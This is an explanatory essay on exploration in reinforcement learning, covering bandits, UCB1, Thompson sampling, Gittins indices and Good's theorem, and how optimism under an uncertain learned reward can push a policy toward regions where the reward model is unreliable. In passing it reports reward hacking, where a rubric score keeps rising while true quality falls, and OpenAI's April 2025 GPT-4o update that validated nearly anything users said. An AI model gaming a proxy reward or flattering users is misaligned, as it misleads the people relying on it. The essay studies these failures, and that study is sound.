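# How optimism under reward uncertainty draws learning agents toward unreliable regions

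## Learned rewards, uncertainty and exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its choices. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. It seldom starts with accurate estimates of how good each option is, so it has to choose between the option with the best record and options with little or no record. Picking an option partly to learn about it is called exploration.

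*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that chooses articles for visitors to the Yahoo! front page, where editors kept adding new stories and removing old ones. The program scores each article by estimating the chance that the visitor will click on it, then adding a margin that is wider when there is less data behind the estimate. A new article has no click data, so its estimate starts at zero and its score consists entirely of the margin. That score can still be higher than the score of an article with a good record, in which case the visitor sees the new article because the program is uncertain about it.

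Researchers use "optimism" to mean ranking options by a plausible high value of their reward instead of by the expected value. The margin between the two values is an example of an exploration bonus. The best-known exploration rules, upper-confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, both favour uncertain options, though by different means. Optimism does little harm on a news page, because the margin narrows whether or not the visitor clicks, and a dull article drops down the ranking.

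Instead of learning from direct feedback such as clicks, many systems, especially language models, now train on a reward that is itself estimated from a limited number of human judgements. This estimate is a learned proxy for what people want. Where there are few judgements, the proxy is uncertain and may also be badly wrong. A rule that favours uncertain options can therefore lead an agent to the regions where the proxy is least reliable. But uncertainty about the reward can also be a reason to stop and ask an overseer, meaning a human who can answer the agent's questions or halt it. What determines whether an uncertain agent tries an option or leaves the decision to someone else?

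### Agents, bandits and decision processes

An agent chooses among actions and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. Its actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. It receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy it might learn is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

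The simplest decision problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round the agent picks one of several options and receives a reward, which ends the round. It sees the payoff of only the option it chose. For example, if an agent choosing articles for a front page shows a teenager one on retirement plans, it doesn't learn whether the teenager would have clicked on one about iPods. In a contextual bandit, the agent also receives some information before it chooses, such as the visitor's age.

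In a Markov decision process, actions also have lasting consequences. Each action moves the world from its current state to a new one with certain probabilities. The process is defined by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The thermostat faces this type of problem because heating now changes the temperature at the next step. Lambert explains that training a language model on human preferences is usually closer to a contextual bandit, because the prompt is the context, the entire response counts as a single action, and the episode ends after one score.

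Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. Over T rounds, it is the expected total reward of always choosing the best option minus the expected total reward of the agent's actual choices. If the best article would get clicks from 6% of visitors and the agent shows 1,000 visitors an article that gets clicks from 4%, its regret is 20 clicks. Regret is defined by the true reward, so an agent with almost no regret as measured by a proxy can still have a great deal as judged by the people the proxy stands for.

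### Fitting a reward to human comparisons

An engineer can write down the reward for a thermostat, but nobody has a formula for a helpful summary or a tactful answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a language model to imitate good human-written answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's responses, and fit a reward model, a network that scores any response to any prompt, to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

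The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers fit the network by adjusting it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected one). If the network gives one response a 73% probability of being preferred, the comparison contributes 0.31 to the average when the person chose that response and 1.31 when they chose the other. The network is typically a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

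Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. For the same reason, a reward model is trustworthy only near its data. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and one feature is the number of invented citations. If no pair in the data differed in that number, its weight has no effect on the probability of any recorded choice. Large positive and large negative weights then fit the data equally well, and the weight the model ends up with depends on where training began and on what else the feature resembles. A deep network learns its own features, but it has the same problem with differences that its data never contained. Features that do appear in the data can also mislead. Longer answers are often better, and a reward model may learn to give higher scores for length, as the textbook *From Approximation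 to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Experiments support this, though the measured effects are moderate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model judged 72.3% of comparisons correctly on familiar material, and 65.69% after the experimenters replaced certain words in the responses with random ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared reward models trained on several public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback. How well the training comparisons connected with the test comparisons partly explained the models' accuracy. But the dataset with the best connection did not produce the most accurate model, because UltraFeedback's own training data led to much larger gaps between scores.

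Random word swaps are a milder test than training. A policy in training changes its responses in whatever direction raises the score, and it can arrive at styles and formats that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee accuracy on these new responses, since the held-out pairs come from the old distribution. An unreliable region is a set of situations or responses where the proxy may be far from the true reward because the data there are few or misleading.

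### Goodhart's law and the KL penalty

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about optimising a proxy. Once people aim for a high score on some measure, the score becomes a worse guide to whatever they wanted it to track. In a well-known story, a British bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. The alignment researcher John Wentworth used this story in a comment on the blog post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* to argue that the problem is mainly one of generalisation, not small errors. If a proxy were within ε of the true value everywhere, the option that maximises the proxy would be within 2ε of the best, because the proxy can overrate the winner by at most ε and underrate the true best by at most ε. The bounty failed because, once snake farms existed, the number of dead snakes was no longer even a rough guide to how many wild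 ones remained. A proxy can also stop tracking quality during a training run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run in which a language model trained on medical questions against a grading rubric. At first the rubric score and a separate score representing true quality rose together. Around step 240 the quality score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

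Developers commonly respond by charging the policy for moving away from its starting point. Instead of the expected score alone, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref a reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the new policy often produces responses that the reference would hardly ever produce. The coefficient β sets the price. The best policy under this objective, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point, multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.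 Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference, one of which scores a point higher. At β = 1 the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

The penalty contains no estimate of the reward model's error. It protects the policy to the extent that people compared responses like those of the reference model, because staying close to the reference then keeps the policy close to the data. It heavily penalizes an excellent response that the reference rarely produces, but adds no extra penalty when the reward model overrates a common one.

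### Two sorts of uncertainty, and how to estimate one of them

Uncertainty about a reward can be epistemic or aleatoric, a distinction that Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce. A reward model trained only on English comparisons has a lot of it when scoring an answer in Welsh, and a few thousand Welsh comparisons would remove most of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains no matter how much data one collects. If many people compare two equally accurate answers, one brisk and one chatty, perhaps 60% will prefer the brisk one. More labels would make the estimate of that percentage more precise, but the next person's choice would remain uncertain.

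The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest, because how much randomness is irreducible depends on the information the model has. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts disagreement among annotators as aleatoric, which is a reasonable working rule. But annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so a model given information about them could predict some of the disagreement.

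The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters for exploration because only epistemic uncertainty gives the agent something to learn. An ordinary reward model does not separate the two. It outputs one score per response, and equal scores for two responses imply a 50% preference whether people are evenly split or the model was not trained on anything similar.

The usual remedy is an ensemble of several reward models, trained on the same task from different random starting points and sometimes on different samples of the data. The average of their scores serves as the reward estimate, and the standard deviation, called ensemble disagreement, serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes this measure in its comparison of methods. Suppose five models score one response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5. Both average 2, but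 the standard deviation is 0.07 for the first response and about 2.5 for the second. The models tend to agree near plentiful data, where they have all had to fit the same choices, but can disagree far from it.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Models that share their data and most of their architecture can also make the same mistake. Under misspecification, where none of the agent's hypotheses is true, the models may disagree little even when their error is large.

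### What the agent observes after it acts

Whether exploration can correct a mistaken score depends on what comes back after an action, and here three settings need separate treatment.

With *observed rewards*, the agent sees the true reward after each action. The Yahoo! program worked this way, if the site's goal is clicks. So does training on mathematics or code when an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. If the agent overrates an option, trying it produces the evidence that corrects the estimate. The setting is partly an idealisation, because a click is not the same as a reader's satisfaction. Liu and colleagues also caution that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out qualities such as tone and safety.

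With *occasional labels*, the agent trains on a learned proxy, but people keep supplying new judgements and the reward model changes with them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used uncertainty to decide which judgements to request. Their language model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of a hundred small networks predicted the outcome of every possible comparison. The pair with the most varied predictions went to the rater, which in this experiment was another reward model. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a remark about water-rich foods, the selected pair was "positive" against "Neutral." The pair with the least variation was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those would have given the model almost no new information. A policy can also move further on an outdated proxy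 when the interval between labels is longer. One scheme in the same study collected 400 batches of 64 comparisons before fitting the reward model and the policy afresh, while another updated both after every batch.

New labels pull the proxy toward whatever the labels measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that, according to OpenAI, training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal had overpowered the main rewards. The ratings were recent and plentiful.

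With *proxy scores only*, developers collect the comparisons once, freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. The agent may still discover which responses the reward model scores highly, but it learns nothing about whether those scores are right. However often the agent produces a dubious response, the frozen model gives it the same score. The uncertainty that made the response attractive therefore does not shrink, and neither does any bonus attached to it.

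## Why an uncertain option can be worth more than its expected reward

An agent that chooses repeatedly can gain by trying an option with a poor expected reward, because it can drop the option if the first result is bad. Suppose a safe option pays 0 every round. An unfamiliar option pays either +1 every round or −1 every round, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first case and 0.6 to the second. The unfamiliar option's expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per round, so an agent that chooses only once should choose the safe option.

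Now give the agent T rounds and let it see what it earns. It can try the unfamiliar option once, keep it if it pays +1, and otherwise switch to the safe option for good. With probability 0.4 it collects T in total, and with probability 0.6 it loses 1 and then earns nothing. The plan has an expected total of

0.4T − 0.6.

Trying the unfamiliar option once, then keeping it only if it turns out to be better than the safe one, earns an average of −0.2 over one round, +0.2 over two and 3.4 over ten. Over the same ten rounds, always playing safe earns 0, and committing to the unfamiliar option from the start earns −2 on average.

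This agent is risk-neutral. It maximises its expected total reward, so it would be indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for 0 or 2. It tries the option because it can keep a good option for all T rounds but drop a bad one after a single round. If the option is good with probability p, this plan is worth pT − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/(T + 1). With ten rounds to go, a 10% chance that the option is good is enough to justify trying it.

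### Choosing before and after learning

Let U be the option's true reward per round, and let the alternative pay 0. An agent that must choose before learning U can expect max(E[U], 0). An agent that learns U first takes the option only when U is positive, and can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The second quantity is never smaller:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function, meaning one whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The graph of max(u, 0) is flat up to zero and then rises. In the example, the line between the graph's points at u = −1 and u = +1 has a height of 0.4 at the average, u = −0.2, while the graph has a height of 0 there. The gap of 0.4 per round is the value of information. Knowing U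 in advance would be worth 0.4T over T rounds, and an agent that has to find out by trying the option gets 0.6 less on average.

Widening the spread of U can raise the value of information without changing the expected reward. An option that gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.49 and −10 with probability 0.51 also averages −0.2, but learning its true reward before choosing is worth 4.9 per round. A risk-neutral agent can therefore appear to prefer uncertainty. The same inequality appears in the off-switch game, a model in which an agent gains by letting a human veto its plans.

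Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the choice. Suppose a free test identifies the unfamiliar option correctly with probability q, whether the option is good or bad. Taking the option only after a favourable result earns 0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6 per round. A test that is right 80% of the time is therefore worth 0.2 per round, half as much as a perfect one. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result only raises the probability that the option is good to 50%. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the corresponding point that the best exploration strategy reduces only the uncertainty that prevents higher future rewards.

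### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of the inequality in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Good showed that if an observation is free, observing before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing immediately. It is strictly higher unless one act would be best whatever the observation revealed.

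Write P(e) for the probability of observing result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The agent's prospects are then

- choosing now: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)
- observing first: Σ P(e) · (the maximum over a of EU(a | e))

An agent that observes before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. If it can set a different tax regime in each State, it will do at least as well as if it had to impose one on the whole country.

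Others found the argument before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces closely related versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

The theorem has several assumptions. Making the observation must carry no penalty, and it must not change the values of the acts or the facts that determine the payoffs. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The possible results must also be mutually exclusive, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes's rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

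### When free information does harm

Philosophers have built cases in which a seemingly rational agent should turn down free information. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts the simplest one from earlier work. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense, should not read a plot summary first. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the traditional reply is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases. That reply fits this case well, because the summary would spoil the suspense.

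The reply is less convincing for another of Schwarz's cases. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes a person would choose without any evidence, and has put $1 in that box. The person can read a note that is 90% likely to identify the right box. Someone who doesn't read the note can expect $1, because the money is in the box they would choose anyway. Someone who reads it will follow it and can expect only $0.90. Schwarz's analysis assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about.

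Good's theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the person to leave the transparent one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking the opaque box alone. If the predictor is just as reliable about people who are allowed to look inside the opaque box first, the theory also recommends refusing to look. People who look would take both boxes whatever they saw, and people who take both generally find the opaque one empty.

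Ahmed and Salow question the assumption about mutually exclusive results. Their clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance reveals the position only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, the viewer can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd", although the position is odd. The reverse happens when the position is even. The viewer can buy either of two bets, one on odd and one on even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. The viewer should decline both before looking, but will always buy the losing one after looking.

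The results of a glance overlap, since 53 is compatible with what one would see at 52, 53 or 54. The case depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. It also requires the neighbouring positions to remain fairly probable after the glance, because a viewer who was 80% confident in the true position would bet correctly.

The other case concerns people who do not maximise expected utility. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose one draw from 100 numbers determines the payoffs in both choices, and before choosing, a person can find out whether the number is among the eleven for which the options pay differently. If it is, both choices become the same one,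 between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. In at least one of them, the person would then be willing to take the option they originally rejected, so they have a reason to avoid finding out. Whether such preferences are irrational is disputed.

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle that still holds despite these problems: it never hurts to be able to make one's act depend on the true answer to a question. For example, being able to program a computer to bet according to the clock hand's exact position would not make someone worse off, even if they never learned the position.

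A bandit agent that records exact payoffs, maximises expected reward and faces no predictors avoids these problems. A more practical limit is that Good's guarantee holds only under the agent's own probabilities. Suppose an agent gives each of many unfamiliar options a 40% chance of being good, when only 5% are. Over ten rounds, it expects to gain 3.4 by trying one, but on average it loses 0.45.

### Planning over beliefs

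To calculate what an experiment is worth, an agent has to plan for what it might learn. The Bayes-adaptive decision process makes this an ordinary planning problem by including the agent's information in the state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) defines each augmented state as the state of the world together with the history of observations so far. The history determines the current probability of each hypothesis about the environment. The chance of moving to a new state is the average of the chances under the different hypotheses, weighted by those probabilities. A policy that maximises expected reward in this larger process is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on average under the agent's initial beliefs.

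In the +1/−1 example, the agent can be in one of three states of information: it does not know what the option pays, it knows the option is good, or it knows the option is bad. With T − 1 rounds left, knowing that the option is good is worth T − 1, and knowing that it is bad is worth 0. Trying the option with T rounds left is therefore worth

−0.2 + 0.4(T − 1) = 0.4T − 0.6.

The −0.2 is the expected reward of the trial itself, and the 0.4(T − 1) is the extra value of what the agent can do with the result. Planning produces this extra value without a separate exploration bonus.

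Exact planning is difficult because there are so many possible histories. Suppose an option either succeeds or fails each time, and the agent only needs to count the successes and failures. Planning 200 trials ahead involves about 20,000 combinations of counts for one option and about 70 million for two. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains that in decision processes where actions also change the state of the world, exact solutions are impractical to compute even for tiny problems.

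Guez and colleagues approximated the solution by repeatedly drawing a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs, simulating a future in it, and averaging the results. In a standard maze problem, their agent earned an average total reward of 965, against 818 for the best earlier method in their comparison. A method that added a bonus for rarely tried actions earned 185. But on a simpler problem, the bonus method earned 386, almost as much as their agent's 388.

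Agents trained without this kind of planning may explore far too little. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language-model agents often fail in unfamiliar environments because they act on prior knowledge before learning enough about their surroundings. Agents trained only to complete tasks behaved narrowly and repetitively. To address this, the researchers trained agents to explore and gave them a budget of interactions for gathering information before they began the task.

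### The Gittins index

In the 1970s John Gittins proved that an agent can solve a bandit problem exactly by calculating one number for each option separately and always choosing the option with the highest number. The theorem requires that rewards be discounted by a constant factor γ, and that an option's state change only when the agent chooses it. The result surprised people in the field. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats a story about an expert who did not think the problem was of a kind that could be solved.

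An option's Gittins index is the fixed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between starting with the option and taking the payment. Once the agent switches to the fixed payment, it learns nothing more about the option, so it has no reason to switch back. Weber also describes the index as a fair charge, the most a gambler would pay per round to play at least once more, with the right to stop at any time afterwards. The charge can exceed the expected reward because the gambler has the right to stop.

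The +1/−1 option is simple enough to calculate by hand. With γ = 0.9, a payment of λ every round has a total discounted value of 10λ. Trying the option first is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10λ) = 3.4 + 5.4λ.

The two are equal when λ is about 0.74, so the agent should try an option with an expected reward of −0.2 even if the alternative is a guaranteed 0.7 per round.

Most options take more than one trial to assess. Suppose an option pays 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Statisticians often describe beliefs about such a probability with a Beta distribution, Beta(s, f), whose mean is s/(s + f). Under Beta(1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each success adds one to s, and each failure adds one to f.

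Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index by charging λ per round and working backwards from a distant round. Writing m for the mean, the value of continuing with the right to stop is

V(s, f) = max{ m − λ + γ[m · V(s + 1, f) + (1 − m) · V(s, f + 1)], 0 }.

The index is the lowest charge at which V equals 0. A computer finds it by repeatedly trying a charge, checking whether V is positive, and halving the range that can contain the index. Starting from Beta(1, 1) with γ = 0.9, looking 60 rounds ahead gives the index to within about 0.0001.

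The table gives indices for three beliefs with the same mean. The values for γ = 0.9 come from Weber, and those for γ = 0.75 from a 1979 table by Gittins that *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces.

| Belief about the success rate | Expected reward | Index at γ = 0.75 | Index at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.6211 | 0.7029 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5760 | 0.6346 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.5 | 0.5554 | 0.6010 |

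The premium over the expected reward shrinks as data accumulate and grows when the agent gives more weight to the future. It can also reverse the ranking of two options. Weber compares two drugs at γ = 0.9. With current beliefs of Beta(2, 3) and Beta(6, 7) about their success rates, the drugs have means of 0.40 and 0.46 but indices of 0.5163 and 0.5156. The Bayes-optimal choice for the next patient is the drug with the lower estimated success rate, because there is less evidence about it and so more to learn.

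Very patient agents rank options approximately by a high but plausible estimate of their average reward. For options with normally distributed rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that the Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent believes there is a 99% chance that the true average is below this quantile. So optimism can approximate optimal behaviour in an agent with no preference for risk.

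### What the premium depends on

In the +1/−1 example, the premium of 0.4(T − 1) exists because the agent observes the option's reward, has rounds left to use that knowledge, and can abandon a bad option.

In the last round, T − 1 is zero, so the option is worth its expected reward of −0.2 and the agent should decline it. Delayed results also lower the option's value. If the agent has ten rounds but learns the outcome of a trial five rounds late, only four rounds remain to exploit a good result, and the trial is worth −0.2 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 instead of 3.4.

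The premium also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a bad first trial loses the agent C instead of 1, the plan is worth 0.4T − 0.6C, which over ten rounds is positive only if C is below about 6.7. If a bad trial leads into a trap, where the agent loses 1 in every remaining round whatever it does, the plan is worth 0.4T − 0.6T = −0.2T, and the premium disappears even though the agent sees exactly what happened. An agent that could ask someone about the option beforehand would avoid the risk of a bad trial.

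If the agent never sees the true reward, the probability that the option is good stays at 0.4 however often the agent tries it. Every trial then has an expected value of −0.2, and the best plan is never to try it. Occasional feedback restores part of the premium. With a one-in-ten chance that someone reveals the true reward after a trial, a single trial with ten rounds available is worth −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 9 = 0.16.

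A policy trained against a frozen reward model receives only the model's scores, not the true reward. If it plans as though those scores were the true reward, it will still assign extra value to trying uncertain responses, even though no later observation can correct the reward model's mistakes.

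## How exploration rules turn uncertainty into choices

Exact Bayes-optimal planning is rarely practical, so most agents follow a simple exploration rule based only on the data they have so far. Two such rules, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, can lead to different actions given the same data.

Suppose an agent has pulled arm A of a two-armed slot machine 90 times and arm B 10 times. A paid 1 on 54 pulls and B paid 1 on 4. All other pulls paid 0. A's average is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, but with only ten pulls of B, it could still be the better arm.

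### UCB1

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 as a simple variant of an earlier rule. The agent tries every option once. From then on, it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that option. The second term is the exploration bonus. After 100 pulls, 2 ln t is 9.21, so A's bonus is √(9.21/90) = 0.32 and B's is √(9.21/10) = 0.96. The scores are 0.92 for A and 1.36 for B, and the agent picks B.

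B's score is higher than any reward the arm can give. Auer and colleagues made the bonus this large so that the true average would almost always lie below the score. For any given number of pulls, the chance that the true average is not below the score is at most 1/t⁴, which is one in a hundred million when t is 100.

They also tested UCB1-TUNED, which multiplies ln t / n by an upper estimate of the variance of the option's rewards, capped at 1/4. It scores A at 0.71 and B at 0.74, so the agent still picks B, but one failure would send it back to A. UCB1-TUNED did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

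Because the bonus grows with t, the score of a neglected option slowly rises. If the agent pulled only A until it had made 10,000 pulls in total, B's bonus would grow from 0.96 to 1.36. The agent therefore eventually returns to options it dropped after an unlucky start.

### Thompson sampling

The other rule is much older. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) worked out how to compare treatments using small samples, to help plan further research. He proposed the rule for clinical trials with two treatments, according to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). Researchers largely ignored it for decades, though several rediscovered it.

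The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one reward function at random from the posterior, which is the agent's probability distribution over reward functions given the data so far.
2. Take the action that would be best if that reward function were the true one.
3. Observe the result and update the posterior by Bayes's rule.

For the slot machine, a reward function is a pair of success rates. If the agent began with every rate equally likely, its belief about A is now Beta(55, 37) and its belief about B is Beta(5, 7). If it draws 0.62 for A and 0.37 for B, it pulls A. The draw for B is higher about 11% of the time, so the agent pulls B that often. This is also the probability that B is the better arm, given the agent's beliefs. Russo and colleagues warn that the first step is commonly misread as drawing a plausible outcome of the next pull, when the agent actually draws a plausible success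 rate.

| Rule | Arm A | Arm B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| UCB1 | 0.92 | 1.36 | B |
| UCB1-TUNED | 0.71 | 0.74 | B |
| Thompson sampling | picks A 89% of the time | picks B 11% of the time | Usually A |

Extra uncertainty always raises an option's UCB1 score, but its effect on Thompson sampling depends on which option looks better. B has the lower average, so a wider spread of plausible rates makes its sampled rate more likely to exceed A's. If B had the higher average, a wider spread would usually make the agent choose B less often.

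The simplest alternative to both rules is to pick the option with the best average most of the time and a random option otherwise. Russo and colleagues show why this wastes trials. Suppose an agent has tried two options 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third five times, with two successes. Random exploration tries the second and third equally often, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling chooses the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

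Thompson sampling also works when there are too many options to try one by one. In one of the tutorial's simulations, a commuter has 184,756 possible routes to work. Each morning she draws a plausible travel time for every stretch of road and takes the route that would be fastest given those times. Learning about one stretch improves her estimate for every route that uses it.

With neural networks, calculating the exact posterior takes too much computation. One substitute is an ensemble of networks, from which the agent picks one at random and acts as though it were correct. When the networks disagree about an option, the agent chooses it if it happens to pick a network that rates it highly. Russo and colleagues found that 30 networks were enough for very good results in their test problem, while agents with smaller ensembles were more likely to settle on a poor option too early.

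### Why optimism earns low regret

An agent that overrates an option will try it and discover the mistake, but it may never again try an option it underrates. Russo and colleagues illustrate the danger of underrating with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate starts with the worst one and succeeds twice. It still expects only 50% from the other two, so it is likely to stay with the worst option indefinitely, estimating that option's success rate accurately but learning nothing about the others.

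Optimism replaces mistakes of this kind with mistakes the agent can discover. If B keeps succeeding on 40% of its pulls, UCB1 picks it about 25 more times in a row. By then B has 14 successes in 35 pulls and a score of 0.925, just below A's 0.928. If A's true rate is 0.6, those 25 pulls produce about five fewer successes than pulling A would have. The same 25 results would reduce Thompson sampling's chance of picking B from 11% to about 2%.

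Auer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof. Suppose the average reward of some option is Δ lower than that of the best option. UCB1 can pick the worse option only if at least one of these is true:

- the best option has been so unlucky that its score is below its true average
- the worse option has been so lucky that its average so far exceeds its true average by more than its bonus
- the worse option's bonus is still larger than Δ/2.

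Luck this extreme is so rare that, over the whole run, the first two cases account for fewer than four expected pulls. The third becomes impossible once the agent has pulled the option 8 ln T / Δ² times, where T is the total number of rounds. Each pull of the worse option costs Δ on average. Adding up the cost over all the worse options gives

expected regret ≤ Σ 8 ln T / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ.

For two options whose average rewards differ by 0.2, the bound on expected regret is 369 after 10,000 rounds and 553 after a million. Always choosing the worse option would give regrets of 2,000 and 200,000 over the same numbers of rounds.

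Some of this regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least in proportion to ln T for any strategy whose average regret per round falls to zero on every problem of a given type. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, such a strategy must eventually pull the worse arm at least about 12 ln T times, while UCB1's guarantee allows up to about 200 ln T. According to Russo and colleagues, later proofs showed that Thompson sampling reaches Lai and Robbins's limit when rewards are either 0 or 1.

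Bounds that depend on the gap are of little use when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, UCB1's bound is over 7,000, although always choosing the worse option would give a regret of only 100. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a bound that holds for any gaps. With N options, Thompson sampling's regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(NT ln T), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

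Like optimism, random exploration can achieve logarithmic regret. Auer and colleagues proved this for exploration whose probability falls in proportion to 1/t, provided the agent knows a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the rest. When they tuned this rule separately for each of seven test problems, it almost always did best, but with poor tuning its performance usually deteriorated quickly. UCB1-TUNED, which needed no tuning, did about as well as the well-tuned rule in most cases.

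### What the bounds assume

UCB1's bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, and each option's expected reward must stay the same whatever has happened before. It does not require the agent to start with correct beliefs about the options. Many results for Thompson sampling instead concern Bayesian regret, the average regret over problems drawn from the agent's initial beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the agent may do much worse.

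If the success rates change, old data can mislead the agent. Russo and colleagues simulated options whose rates drifted over time. Thompson sampling became less effective when it treated the rates as fixed, but a version that gradually discounted old results kept performing reasonably well.

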